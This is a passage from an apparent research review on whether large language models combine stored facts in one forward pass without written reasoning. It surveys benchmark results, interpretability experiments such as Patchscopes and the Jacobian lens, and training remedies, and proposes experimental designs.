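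The missing training text is a bigger problem for two-hop questions, as it was with GPT-3. König and colleagues note that even developers who publish a model's weights commonly withhold its data mix.

Released models also differ in many ways at once. Newer models need less computation to reach a given benchmark score, but their architecture may not explain all of this improvement, because developers have also tuned their training text towards the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Time is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (architecture) and the result (the score). Selection also distorts comparisons, since some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish the best score.

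Comparing DeepSeek's two V4 models comes closer than most comparisons to isolating the effect of size. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, and DeepSeek trained them on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, respectively. According to DeepSeek, the smaller model has less factual knowledge but reasons about as well if it is allowed to write more. A two-hop test of the pair would have to prevent them from writing out steps and count only questions for which both models answer correctly about each fact separately. Because both models are very large, the test still could not show how either relates to a model with 124 million parameters.

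### A design that would separate size from data

To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to vary size and training text independently. The simplest version has four kinds of model, each with its own average two-hop accuracy on the same invented facts:

| | Invented facts alone | Same facts mixed into ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | A | B |
| Large model | C | D |

A and B are the small model's results on invented and ordinary text, and C and D are the large model's. The effect of size is C − A on invented text and D − B on ordinary text. The effect of using ordinary text instead of invented text is B − A for the small model and D − C for the large one. The existing literature mostly compares A with results from a released model under conditions similar to D. That difference, D − A, equals (B − A) + (D − B), so without B nobody can tell how much of it comes from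 the text and how much from size. If size helps only when the text is ordinary, C − A will be near zero and D − B will be large. Experiments that use only invented facts would then miss the benefit of size, even at a trillion parameters.

The facts would have to be invented in all four cells, so that the experimenter knows which ones the model has seen combined. Each fact should appear equally often and in the same wordings, and the models should share a vocabulary and an architecture. Testing several sizes between the extremes would help locate any threshold. At each size, the experimenter would train from several seeds, test the models before any later training, and record the probability of the right answer as well as exact match. Some choices would still be difficult. If the number of facts is fixed, for example, a larger model has more spare capacity to memorise them, while adding facts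 as the model grows changes the data along with the size.

Repeating training runs is expensive but not prohibitive at moderate scale. Allen-Zhu's runs with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens each took about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000, so he used his budget to try different learning rates instead of repeating seeds. Five runs for each of the two large cells would cost about $1 million.

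With Karmim and colleagues' division of people into two groups, a single run could contain combined facts about one group and only single facts about the other, so there would be no need to train separate models with and without combined facts. König and colleagues warn that comparisons within a run can suffer from interference, because everything the model learns goes into the same weights. Here the interference would be informative, because if combined facts about the first group improved answers about the second, the model would have learned a general skill, which did not happen in the biography experiment.

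DeepSeek-V4-Pro is still 200 times as large as a model with 8 billion parameters. A frontier developer could avoid this difference in size by adding the two groups of invented people to the training text for its next model. König and colleagues report that inserting test material has sometimes lowered a model's accuracy by as much as 5%, though in other cases the harm was negligible. This would test the actual frontier recipe, but with only one random seed.

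## Do large models combine facts without writing out the steps?

Planting invented people in a frontier model's training text requires the developer's cooperation. Anyone with access to a finished model can run a simpler test by asking it a two-hop question about real facts and having it answer without writing anything first. The tester can't control what was in the model's training text, but the test can be run directly on frontier models. Results on such tests have changed a great deal since 2024.

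### Measuring each hop in Llama 2

In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues asked whether Meta's Llama 2 takes the two steps internally, even if its final answer is wrong. They built 45,595 prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A typical prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalls Wonder after reading "the singer of 'Superstition'". They applied the logit lens to the model's internal state at the end of that phrase to get the probability of the first token of Wonder's name. Then they changed the phrase so it no longer described him, replacing either the song with "Thriller" or "the singer" with "a plagiarist". A prompt counted as a success if the original phrase gave the higher probability. A model that ignored the phrase would succeed half the time.

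For the second hop, they tested whether recalling Wonder affects the answer. They took the model's predictions for the next token after the two-hop prompt, p₂, and after the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁, and defined a consistency score:

consistency = −½ × [H(p₁, p₂) + H(p₂, p₁)]

H is cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, so a higher score means the two prompts lead to more similar predictions. Yang and colleagues then calculated whether a tiny change to the internal state, in the direction that most increases recall of Wonder, would raise the score. Chance is again one half. The table shows the share of successes at the best layer for each model size.

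| | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, relation changed | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Only the first of the two hops improved with model size. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might explain why Press and colleagues had found a constant compositionality gap in GPT-3. Ye and colleagues later found a similar pattern in small transformers, which failed at the second hop.

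However, the flat result for the second hop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure counts how often stronger recall would help, not how much. A larger model could make far better use of the bridge entity without raising the figure. The method also follows only one possible route through a single layer, and Yang and colleagues think it may underestimate what the models can do.

The averages combine very different results for different types of question. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the second hop succeeded in 82% to 89% of cases at every model size.

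### Questions without shortcuts

The 2024 prompts used some of the best-known entities in Wikidata, so a model could easily have read about the song and the singer's mother in the same document. That would distort the results of a test that counts right answers. The same group's next study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), tried to remove such questions.

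Its standard example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But its training data also contains many documents that mention Johansson and the United States together, so it could connect the two without identifying the year. It could also ignore Johansson and guess the United States, which has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country.

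The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. Most developers do not publish their training text, so the researchers could only approximate this by searching large public text collections. They also selected relations and facts that were unlikely to occur together and removed cases where a model could guess the answer or infer it from part of the question.

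Each model's score is the share of combined questions it answered correctly when it knew both single facts, which is one minus the compositionality gap. The best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but about 5% when it was a year. An overall score, such as GPT-4o's 7.6%, therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each type the test contains.

One possible reason for the difference is that people often refer to a country indirectly and then say something about it, as in "the president of her home country", but seldom identify a year by someone's birth and then say who hosted the Olympics. If so, facts about countries would have appeared as second hops in training far more often than facts about years, and Ye and colleagues found that small models need to see facts used this way. Another possible reason is that there are fewer countries than years to confuse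 with one another. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

### Two and three hops in newer models

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to avoid shortcuts by using numbers to link unrelated facts. One three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union matches the atomic number of selenium. He built the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

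Greenblatt did not describe any search of training text, so some questions may combine facts that are already connected there. For example, one question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, which works out to 1943. That year's winner received the prize for work on radioactive tracers, and technetium is the most widely used tracer in medicine. Such coincidences seem unlikely to account for many right answers.

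He also tested the effect of adding filler after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler contains no useful information, and the model doesn't write it. It gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel but no additional layers, so this still counts as implicit reasoning.

| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
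| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

In many of these questions, the bridge entity is a year. The best models in the earlier study answered only about 5% of such questions correctly. Anthropic's Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so progress was uneven. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% on a subset of better-known facts.

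Missing knowledge does not explain Opus 4.5's failures, because the model answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Greenblatt reports this check only for Opus 4.5, so an older model such as GPT-4 may have lacked some of the facts.

The Gemini scores may also be too high because Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent this reasoning by writing the start of each reply himself, and he marked a reply wrong if any reasoning came back. He puts the chance that unreported reasoning greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10%.

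On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. If a fourth hop had reduced Gemini's accuracy by the same proportion as the third, it would still have scored about 19%:

34% × (34 ÷ 60) ≈ 19%

The drop was steeper than that, as one might expect if the model runs out of layers before it finishes the chain.

Greenblatt also tested questions in which the model could recall the facts in parallel. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao had predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. He proposed testing this by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got this right in all 128 attempts.

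On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% with the question repeated five times, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% with filler. Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equalled the sum of two facts. This adds one easy lookup, but the model cannot begin it until it has the sum. Accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two sets did not use exactly the same facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Wang and colleagues' small transformer also did much better when it could look up facts in parallel than when one lookup had to follow another.

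### The airport question

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani published a smaller test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote 24 prompts and ran 22 of them 20 times each and the other two 50 times each, for 540 answers per model. He told the models to give the final answer immediately, and OpenAI's programming interface reported zero reasoning tokens every time. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

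One question concerns the inventor who gave his name to Belgrade's international airport. It asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in his surname. The model has to:

1. recall which inventor the airport is named after
2. count the letters in his surname
3. name the element with that atomic number

Subramani left the answers out of his post so that future models would not learn them. He then made the question longer by replacing names with descriptions. He described Belgrade as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, the Danube as the longest river flowing through Ulm, and Ulm as Albert Einstein's birth city.

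| Place named in the question | Steps | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| None, only Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The last step cut Astra's accuracy by about two thirds, although Einstein's birthplace is a well-known fact. This suggests that the chain's length was the problem, at least for this question. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when at least one fact is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two or three.

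However, extra steps do not always lower accuracy. Another prompt asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. A longer version replaces "sake" with the national beverage of a country described by its flag. Astra was right every time on both versions, while Sol scored 0% on the first and 5% on the second. Greenblatt's reason for excluding descriptions such as "the 17th US president" may explain why the added steps did not lower accuracy. Such a phrase appears next to the name so often in text that a model may treat it as another form of the name, which would remove a hop.

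Both models scored 0% on a prompt that gave one example of a coded message and asked them to decode another.

This test was small and informal. Subramani reports exact scores for only seven of the 24 prompts, and he selected those seven because he found them instructive. Sol did badly on all of them, so they probably exaggerate the difference between the models. He also gives no error bars. By a standard calculation, 4 correct answers in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%, and the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. More attempts at the same questions would narrow these ranges, but would only show how reliably a model answers those questions. Measuring how much each hop lowers accuracy would take many different chains.

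Models could also get some answers right by guessing, because all four versions have the same answer and few answers are plausible. If most surnames have four to ten letters, a model choosing at random among the corresponding elements would be right about one time in seven, or 14%. Astra's 20% on the longest version is hardly better.

Subramani acknowledges that Astra might also skip some steps. Few airports are named after inventors, so it could have found this one without working out the city. But its accuracy fell from 100% to 20% when the geography was harder, so it probably did not ignore the geography entirely.

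The main evidence that Astra did not reason in hidden text is OpenAI's own token count, which outsiders cannot check. Subramani adds that Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it had written out the steps. He suspects that its lead comes from a design that runs some layers more than once, although Raschka, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, treats reports of that design as rumours.

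A more systematic test from the same month, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gave Astra 37 sets of problems. One set, n-hop lookup, has 1,000 questions with chains of up to ten hops, and Astra answered all of them correctly without written steps. The post does not describe the task, but if the prompt lists the links, as the name suggests, the model can follow them without recalling any facts.

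Greenblatt found that models are much better at linking facts when the facts are listed for them than when they must recall them from memory. When he gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need and repeated the problem, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of the four-hop ones. When models had to recall the facts, none in his test did clearly better than chance at four hops.

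Chains of recalled facts also seem unusually hard for Astra compared with other work it can do without writing out the steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved so many of the problem sets that the calculation had to include ten imaginary sets of harder problems. Subramani, by contrast, found that Astra often missed questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

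### New combinations and uncombined facts

Together, these tests contradict the claim that transformers in general cannot combine stored facts in one forward pass. Karmim and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the compositionality gap persists in recent frontier models such as Claude and Gemini. It does, since Gemini 3 Pro missed 40% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions even with filler. But the studies Karmim and colleagues cite are from 2024 and 2025, and the 1% two-hop score of their own small models is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

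The claim that each additional hop lowers accuracy has better support. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 34% and then to around chance as Greenblatt lengthened the chains, and Astra's fell on the airport question. Newer models can handle longer chains before they fail, but they still do much better when they write out the steps.

The tests of large models also do not refute the claim about uncombined facts, because they do not isolate facts that a model has never seen combined with others. Removing shortcuts makes it unlikely that a model has seen a particular combination before, but it may still have seen each fact in other combinations. For example, it has probably never read about selenium and a state motto together, but it may well have read sentences that identify a state indirectly and then give its motto. Wang and colleagues' small model could also answer new combinations of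 that kind, but it failed on uncombined facts.

Fine-tuning a large model on invented facts would guarantee that no earlier training text had combined them, but Balesni and colleagues found that models handle facts learned this way differently from facts learned in ordinary training. A decisive test would therefore need facts from the model's original training text, and that text must never state them together.

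Researchers could look for such facts in models whose training text is public. They would need to search for the answer, because any sentence that states the combined fact has to name it. Searching for the name of the bridge entity would miss sentences such as "his wife grew up in Showing", which uses Hay's birthplace without naming her. Researchers could choose answers rare enough that they could read every document that mentions them, but the model may not have learned such rare facts.

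A developer could avoid this by planting two groups of invented facts in the training text, much as Karmim and colleagues did with their small models, and repeating both groups equally often. The text would always name the person a first-group fact is about, which would leave those facts uncombined. It would sometimes refer to the person in a second-group fact indirectly, so that those facts would have served as second hops. The developer would then take the questions for which the model knew both single facts and compare four cases: neither fact is uncombined, only the first-hop fact is, only the second-hop fact is, and both are.

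Under some conditions, Ye and colleagues' small models could learn to use a first fact that had not been combined with another in training, but they never learned to use an uncombined second fact. If a frontier model did as well with uncombined second facts as with the others, the small-model result would not apply to it. If it answered none of 300 different questions with uncombined second facts correctly, its true success rate on them would very probably be below about 1%, and the failure would have persisted despite the increase in size. If it scored, say, 20% on uncombined second facts and 60% on the others, then seeing a fact combined in training helps a frontier model but is not necessary.

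## Do large models use the internal process found in small ones?

A frontier model could fail on facts that weren't combined in training, as the small models did, but for a different reason. Wang and colleagues' small transformers found the bridge entity in their lower layers and looked up the second fact in their upper layers. Researchers can't tell from test scores whether a large model works this way, so they have to examine the internal states that pass from layer to layer.

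### Reading a state and changing it

The logit lens, which converts a middle-layer state into token probabilities, often gives gibberish in early layers, where states have a different form from the model's output. A newer method, Patchscopes, uses the model to put the state into words. Experimenters copy the state they want to read and insert it into a second prompt in place of a dummy word, "x". The second prompt consists of short descriptions, such as that Samsung is a South Korean corporation, and ends at "x". If the model continues with a description of John Lennon, the copied state carried information about Lennon.

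A readable state may still have no effect on the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a state to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test whether the model uses a state, experimenters change that state and let the forward pass continue. They can replace it with a state from another question, delete part of it, or block attention between two positions. If the answer changes as predicted, the model was using the information.

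### Six open models

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used both approaches on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To remove shortcuts, they dropped the question if a model still answered Yoko Ono when given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions a model answered correctly with those it missed despite knowing both single facts.

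Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the end of phrases such as "the performer of Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The answer became readable in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. They also looked for signs that information moved between these two positions, for example by blocking attention from one to the other across seven neighbouring layers. In 71% to 97% of cases, at least one of their methods detected such movement, usually in the middle layers.

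This is the same order as in Wang and colleagues' small transformer, although these models had learned from ordinary text. To find out why the process sometimes failed, Biran and colleagues used back-patching. They recorded a state in a higher layer, ran the prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in a lower layer, so that it went through the lower layers a second time and the model could use facts stored there. The final column gives ranges because they tried this at two positions, the end of the first-hop description and the last word of the prompt. The layer figures are averages for correctly answered questions.

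| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable | Answer first readable | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

These repair rates use a lenient standard, since a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some repairs may be due to chance. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as an analysis tool rather than a practical fix because they could not predict which pair would work. A stricter test would be to choose the pair using one set of questions and try it on another.

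The repairs fit Wang and colleagues' explanation that the upper layers lack the second fact. They would also fit a model that has the fact in its upper layers but runs out of layers before it finishes. Late appearance of the bridge entity alone does not explain every failure. In Llama 3 8B, the entity became readable three layers later on missed questions than on correct ones, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it became readable slightly earlier on missed questions.

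Large models can also fail after finding the bridge entity in time. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work by Yu and colleagues in which the bridge entity was represented so strongly in the upper layers that it outweighed the answer. For example, the model would favour the bridge entity, "John Lennon", over the answer, "Yoko Ono".

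### Answers that appear before the bridge

A model that takes its hops strictly in order must find each entity before it can look up the next. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this on questions with up to four hops, using Patchscopes on Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. It looked only at questions for which a model answered both the full question and each of its single-hop questions correctly.

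They read the bridge entities at the last token of the subject's name and the final answer at the last token of the question. The results for Llama 3 were as follows:

| Hops | First bridge entity, average earliest layer | Final answer, average earliest layer | Questions with the answer readable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The last column covers only questions where both entities were readable (258, 185 and 116 questions). In over a third of these questions, the answer was readable first, so Liu and colleagues' statement that they saw no inversion on two-hop questions is true only of the averages. Biran and colleagues' averages could hide a similar mixture.

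Because a layer can use only what lower layers have computed, an answer present at layer 4 can't depend on a bridge entity that first forms at layer 5. But it could depend on one that formed earlier in a representation Patchscopes missed, so the model may not compute entities in the order they become readable.

The readings are also noisy in early layers. Biran and colleagues inserted each state into every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time, so a state in a 32-layer model has 96 chances to produce the right name. Liu and colleagues used the same setup and warn that common names, such as those of countries, can turn up by coincidence. When they kept only the 10% of continuations most similar to the question, the answer still came first on four-hop questions in Llama 3, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the filtering method. In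 GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average even at four hops, although only 42 questions were available.

As an alternative to a strict sequence, Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated entities at once and later attention layers select among them. Some of these associations come from the subject and others from the rest of the question. For example, the words "the capital of the country" could make several capitals more likely before the model has worked out which country is meant. They describe the chance of a right answer as a sum over routes:

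P(answer) ≈ P(hop-by-hop route) × P(answer by that route) + P(direct route) × P(answer by that route) + other routes

To test whether the direct route affects answers, the researchers ran each question with noise added to the subject's name. They then copied single states from this noisy run into a normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, copying early-layer states at the end of the question lowered this probability more than copying states at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the states at the subject mattered much more. The stronger model may therefore rely less on the direct route, but two models that differ in many ways are weak evidence of a trend.

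### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The same mixture of routes appears in a commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to make the model more likely to answer "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

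The replacement model is an approximation, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the two-step route in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Claude name other state capitals. In a separate test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same question asked about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still named Dallas. The bridge entity, Texas, therefore helped cause the original answer, and on this prompt the edit was strong enough to override the shortcut.

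The experiment shows that a commercial model can take two steps in one forward pass, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The replacement model also copies its attention patterns from the original, and the method doesn't explain them. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that this kind of tracing leaves out the attention computations that carry information between positions. It therefore can't show how "Texas" reaches the place where the model looks up the capital, the middle stage of the small-model process.

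### Fifty unspoken steps

A larger test followed in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They read internal states with a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, it calculates:

token scores = W × J × h

Here h is the state at some layer, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. The ordinary logit lens lacks J, a correction for each layer. J measures how a small change at that layer affects the model's final states, at the current token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The result is a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say at some point.

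In one test, Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge entity with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the new bridge entity in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

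These results could be misleading if the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the answer, "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the patterns for the answers and compared the layers at which the two kinds of edit worked. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer. The order was similar in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, then 49. But all three had begun rising in the list at about the same time, so the steps overlapped even here.

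Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents a newly learned name differently as an answer and as an input. The swaps suggest that the two forms overlap for familiar entities. The Jacobian lens finds patterns that lead the model to say a word, yet inserting one of these patterns also changed the result of the next lookup, which takes the word as input. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap from France to China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed correctly. But across 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 produced the expected answer, or 101 at double strength.

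The 30% of two-hop swaps that failed on Sonnet and Opus do not measure how often those models take shortcuts. Across the 192 swaps, failures were most common when the lens detected the original concept only weakly, and the lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name. The 50 questions were also easy (Sonnet 4.5 scored close to 100% before any intervention), so the experiment helps explain how large models succeed at two-hop questions, but not why they fail on harder ones.

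### Unused but readable, used but unreadable

Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can use a readable pattern for some tasks but not others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with several tasks, and the word "Spanish" was equally readable in all of them. When they swapped that pattern for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

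A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the internal patterns that represent numbers had no effect. When the question asked for the length, the lens did show numbers, and the same swap changed the answer. So a model hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut just because the lens never shows the bridge entity.

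For two-hop questions, the part of the state that the lens can read seems to matter most. Gurnee and colleagues estimated the full internal pattern for each bridge entity by averaging states from many prompts that implied it. The readable part made up only about 10% to 15% of the variation in this pattern, but swapping it alone redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest redirected the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the readable part fixed.

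In another test, the researchers deleted the ten most active word patterns at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely changed.

None of this settles whether answers can form before bridge entities, as Liu and colleagues describe. The inversions they found occurred around layers 4 to 6 of 32, but the Jacobian lens gives mostly meaningless results in the first third of a model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens can't detect them. They also leave open how these patterns change with model size.

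### Why the small-model circuit looks cleaner

Part of the contrast between small and large models comes from their training data. Wang and colleagues assigned their facts at random, so nothing about Russ made one birthplace more likely than another, and a model had no useful basis for guessing the answer to a new combination directly. In ordinary text, Dallas appears near Austin far more often than near Sacramento, and training rewards a model for learning this association as well as the two separate facts. The clean circuit may therefore appear alone in small models because the experiment removes every other way to predict the answer, while a large model would have it alongside other methods.

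Small models don't always develop that circuit either, so finding it in one doesn't guarantee that another uses it. Lin and colleagues' models linked a person directly to a city when the data made this easy. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer, studied by Brinkmann and colleagues, that learned to find paths through a tree by working backwards from the goal, one level per layer, while exploring other parts of the tree in parallel.

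### Which intervention would settle it

Swapping Texas for California shows that the two-step route can control the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it. To measure that, an experimenter could change the city in the prompt and hold the bridge entity constant. Let M be the model's preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento", measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The share of the city's effect that bypasses the bridge entity is:

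direct share = [M(Dallas) − M(Oakland, with Texas held constant)] ÷ [M(Dallas) − M(Oakland)]

Suppose M is 4 for Dallas and −4 for Oakland, and 2 when the prompt names Oakland but the internal state still represents Texas. The direct share is then (4 − 2) ÷ 8, or 25%. The experimenter would have to hold every internal representation of Texas constant, including any that the lens can't detect, because an undetected one that changed with the city would look like a shortcut.

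That would show which routes produce a model's answers. Testing whether the model fails because facts are missing from its upper layers would require facts with a known training history. A developer could reuse the planted facts suggested earlier for testing frontier models. Only some of those facts would have served as second hops in training.

If the model missed a question about Russ's spouse's birthplace, the experimenter could insert a usable state for Hay at the position where the second lookup takes place, first in an upper layer, where Hay normally arrives, and then separately in a lower one. If Wang and colleagues are right, the lower insertion should make the birthplace available whether or not that fact had ever served as a second hop, while the upper insertion should work only if it had. Testing facts that had served as second hops would also show whether the upper insertion fails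 simply because too few layers remain. If neither insertion worked for facts that had never served as second hops, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the form of the inserted state. The experimenter would have to choose the layers beforehand on separate questions, to avoid the hundreds of attempts that make the back-patching results hard to interpret.

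## Do more data, more depth or repeated layers remove the failure?

Inserting internal states by hand can show why a model fails, but it isn't a practical way to run one. Researchers have also tried to prevent the failure by training small transformers on more multi-hop questions, adding layers, or running the same layers several times. If a remedy works for the proposed reason, it should also help a frontier model that has the same weakness.

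### Ten times the questions for each hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. Their larger dataset has 500 invented people in five groups of 100. Twenty relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", link each person to people in the next group. A two-hop question reads "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", and the 12-layer model must reply with the name immediately.

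Every question starts from someone in the first group and follows one of 20 relations at each hop, so there are 100 × 20^k possible questions with k hops. Yao and colleagues trained the models on all the single facts and a random sample of these questions, then tested them on others. They counted a task as learned if accuracy passed 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Accuracy | Accuracy with half as many |
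|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |

The number of questions needed therefore grows roughly as:

20,000 × 10^(k−2)

At this rate a fifth hop would take 20 million questions and a sixth 200 million, though Yao and colleagues stopped at four. The factor of ten is approximate because they tried only a few amounts of data. The threshold for three hops could be between 100,000 and 200,000 questions, and two hops might need fewer than 20,000. On a smaller dataset with 250 people and 10 relations, the models needed 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 questions, a factor of four or five per hop.

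Longer chains need more training data mainly because they allow more combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. That restriction leaves 100 × 1 × 1 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 possible questions, as many as in the two-hop task. Ordinary text mentions some combinations, such as a president's wife, far more often than others, such as a dentist's landlord. A frontier model might therefore learn common combinations from much less data than these figures suggest and still get little practice with rare ones.

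On the smaller dataset, larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, needed as many training questions as the smallest version. Compared with a GPT-2 trained from scratch, one pretrained on ordinary text needed just as many questions on the larger dataset and more on the smaller one. Yao and colleagues ran each check only once, and GPT-2's pretraining was tiny by current standards.

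### Easier questions first

Teaching in stages helped much more. Yao and colleagues trained the model first on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop ones. The model learned the four-hop task from 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Including the 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, the total was 232,000, about a ninth as many.

The order of the questions was essential, because the model still needed 2 million four-hop questions when the same easier questions were mixed in from the start. Yao and colleagues found that staged training first produces layers that retrieve the early bridge entities, and later stages build on them. Ordinary training text mixes easy and hard material, so it is closer to the mixed condition unless the developer deliberately orders it.

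### How many layers a hop takes

Yao and colleagues tested how much depth the task needs by training models with two to five layers on the smaller dataset. They gave each model enough questions for a 12-layer model to succeed.

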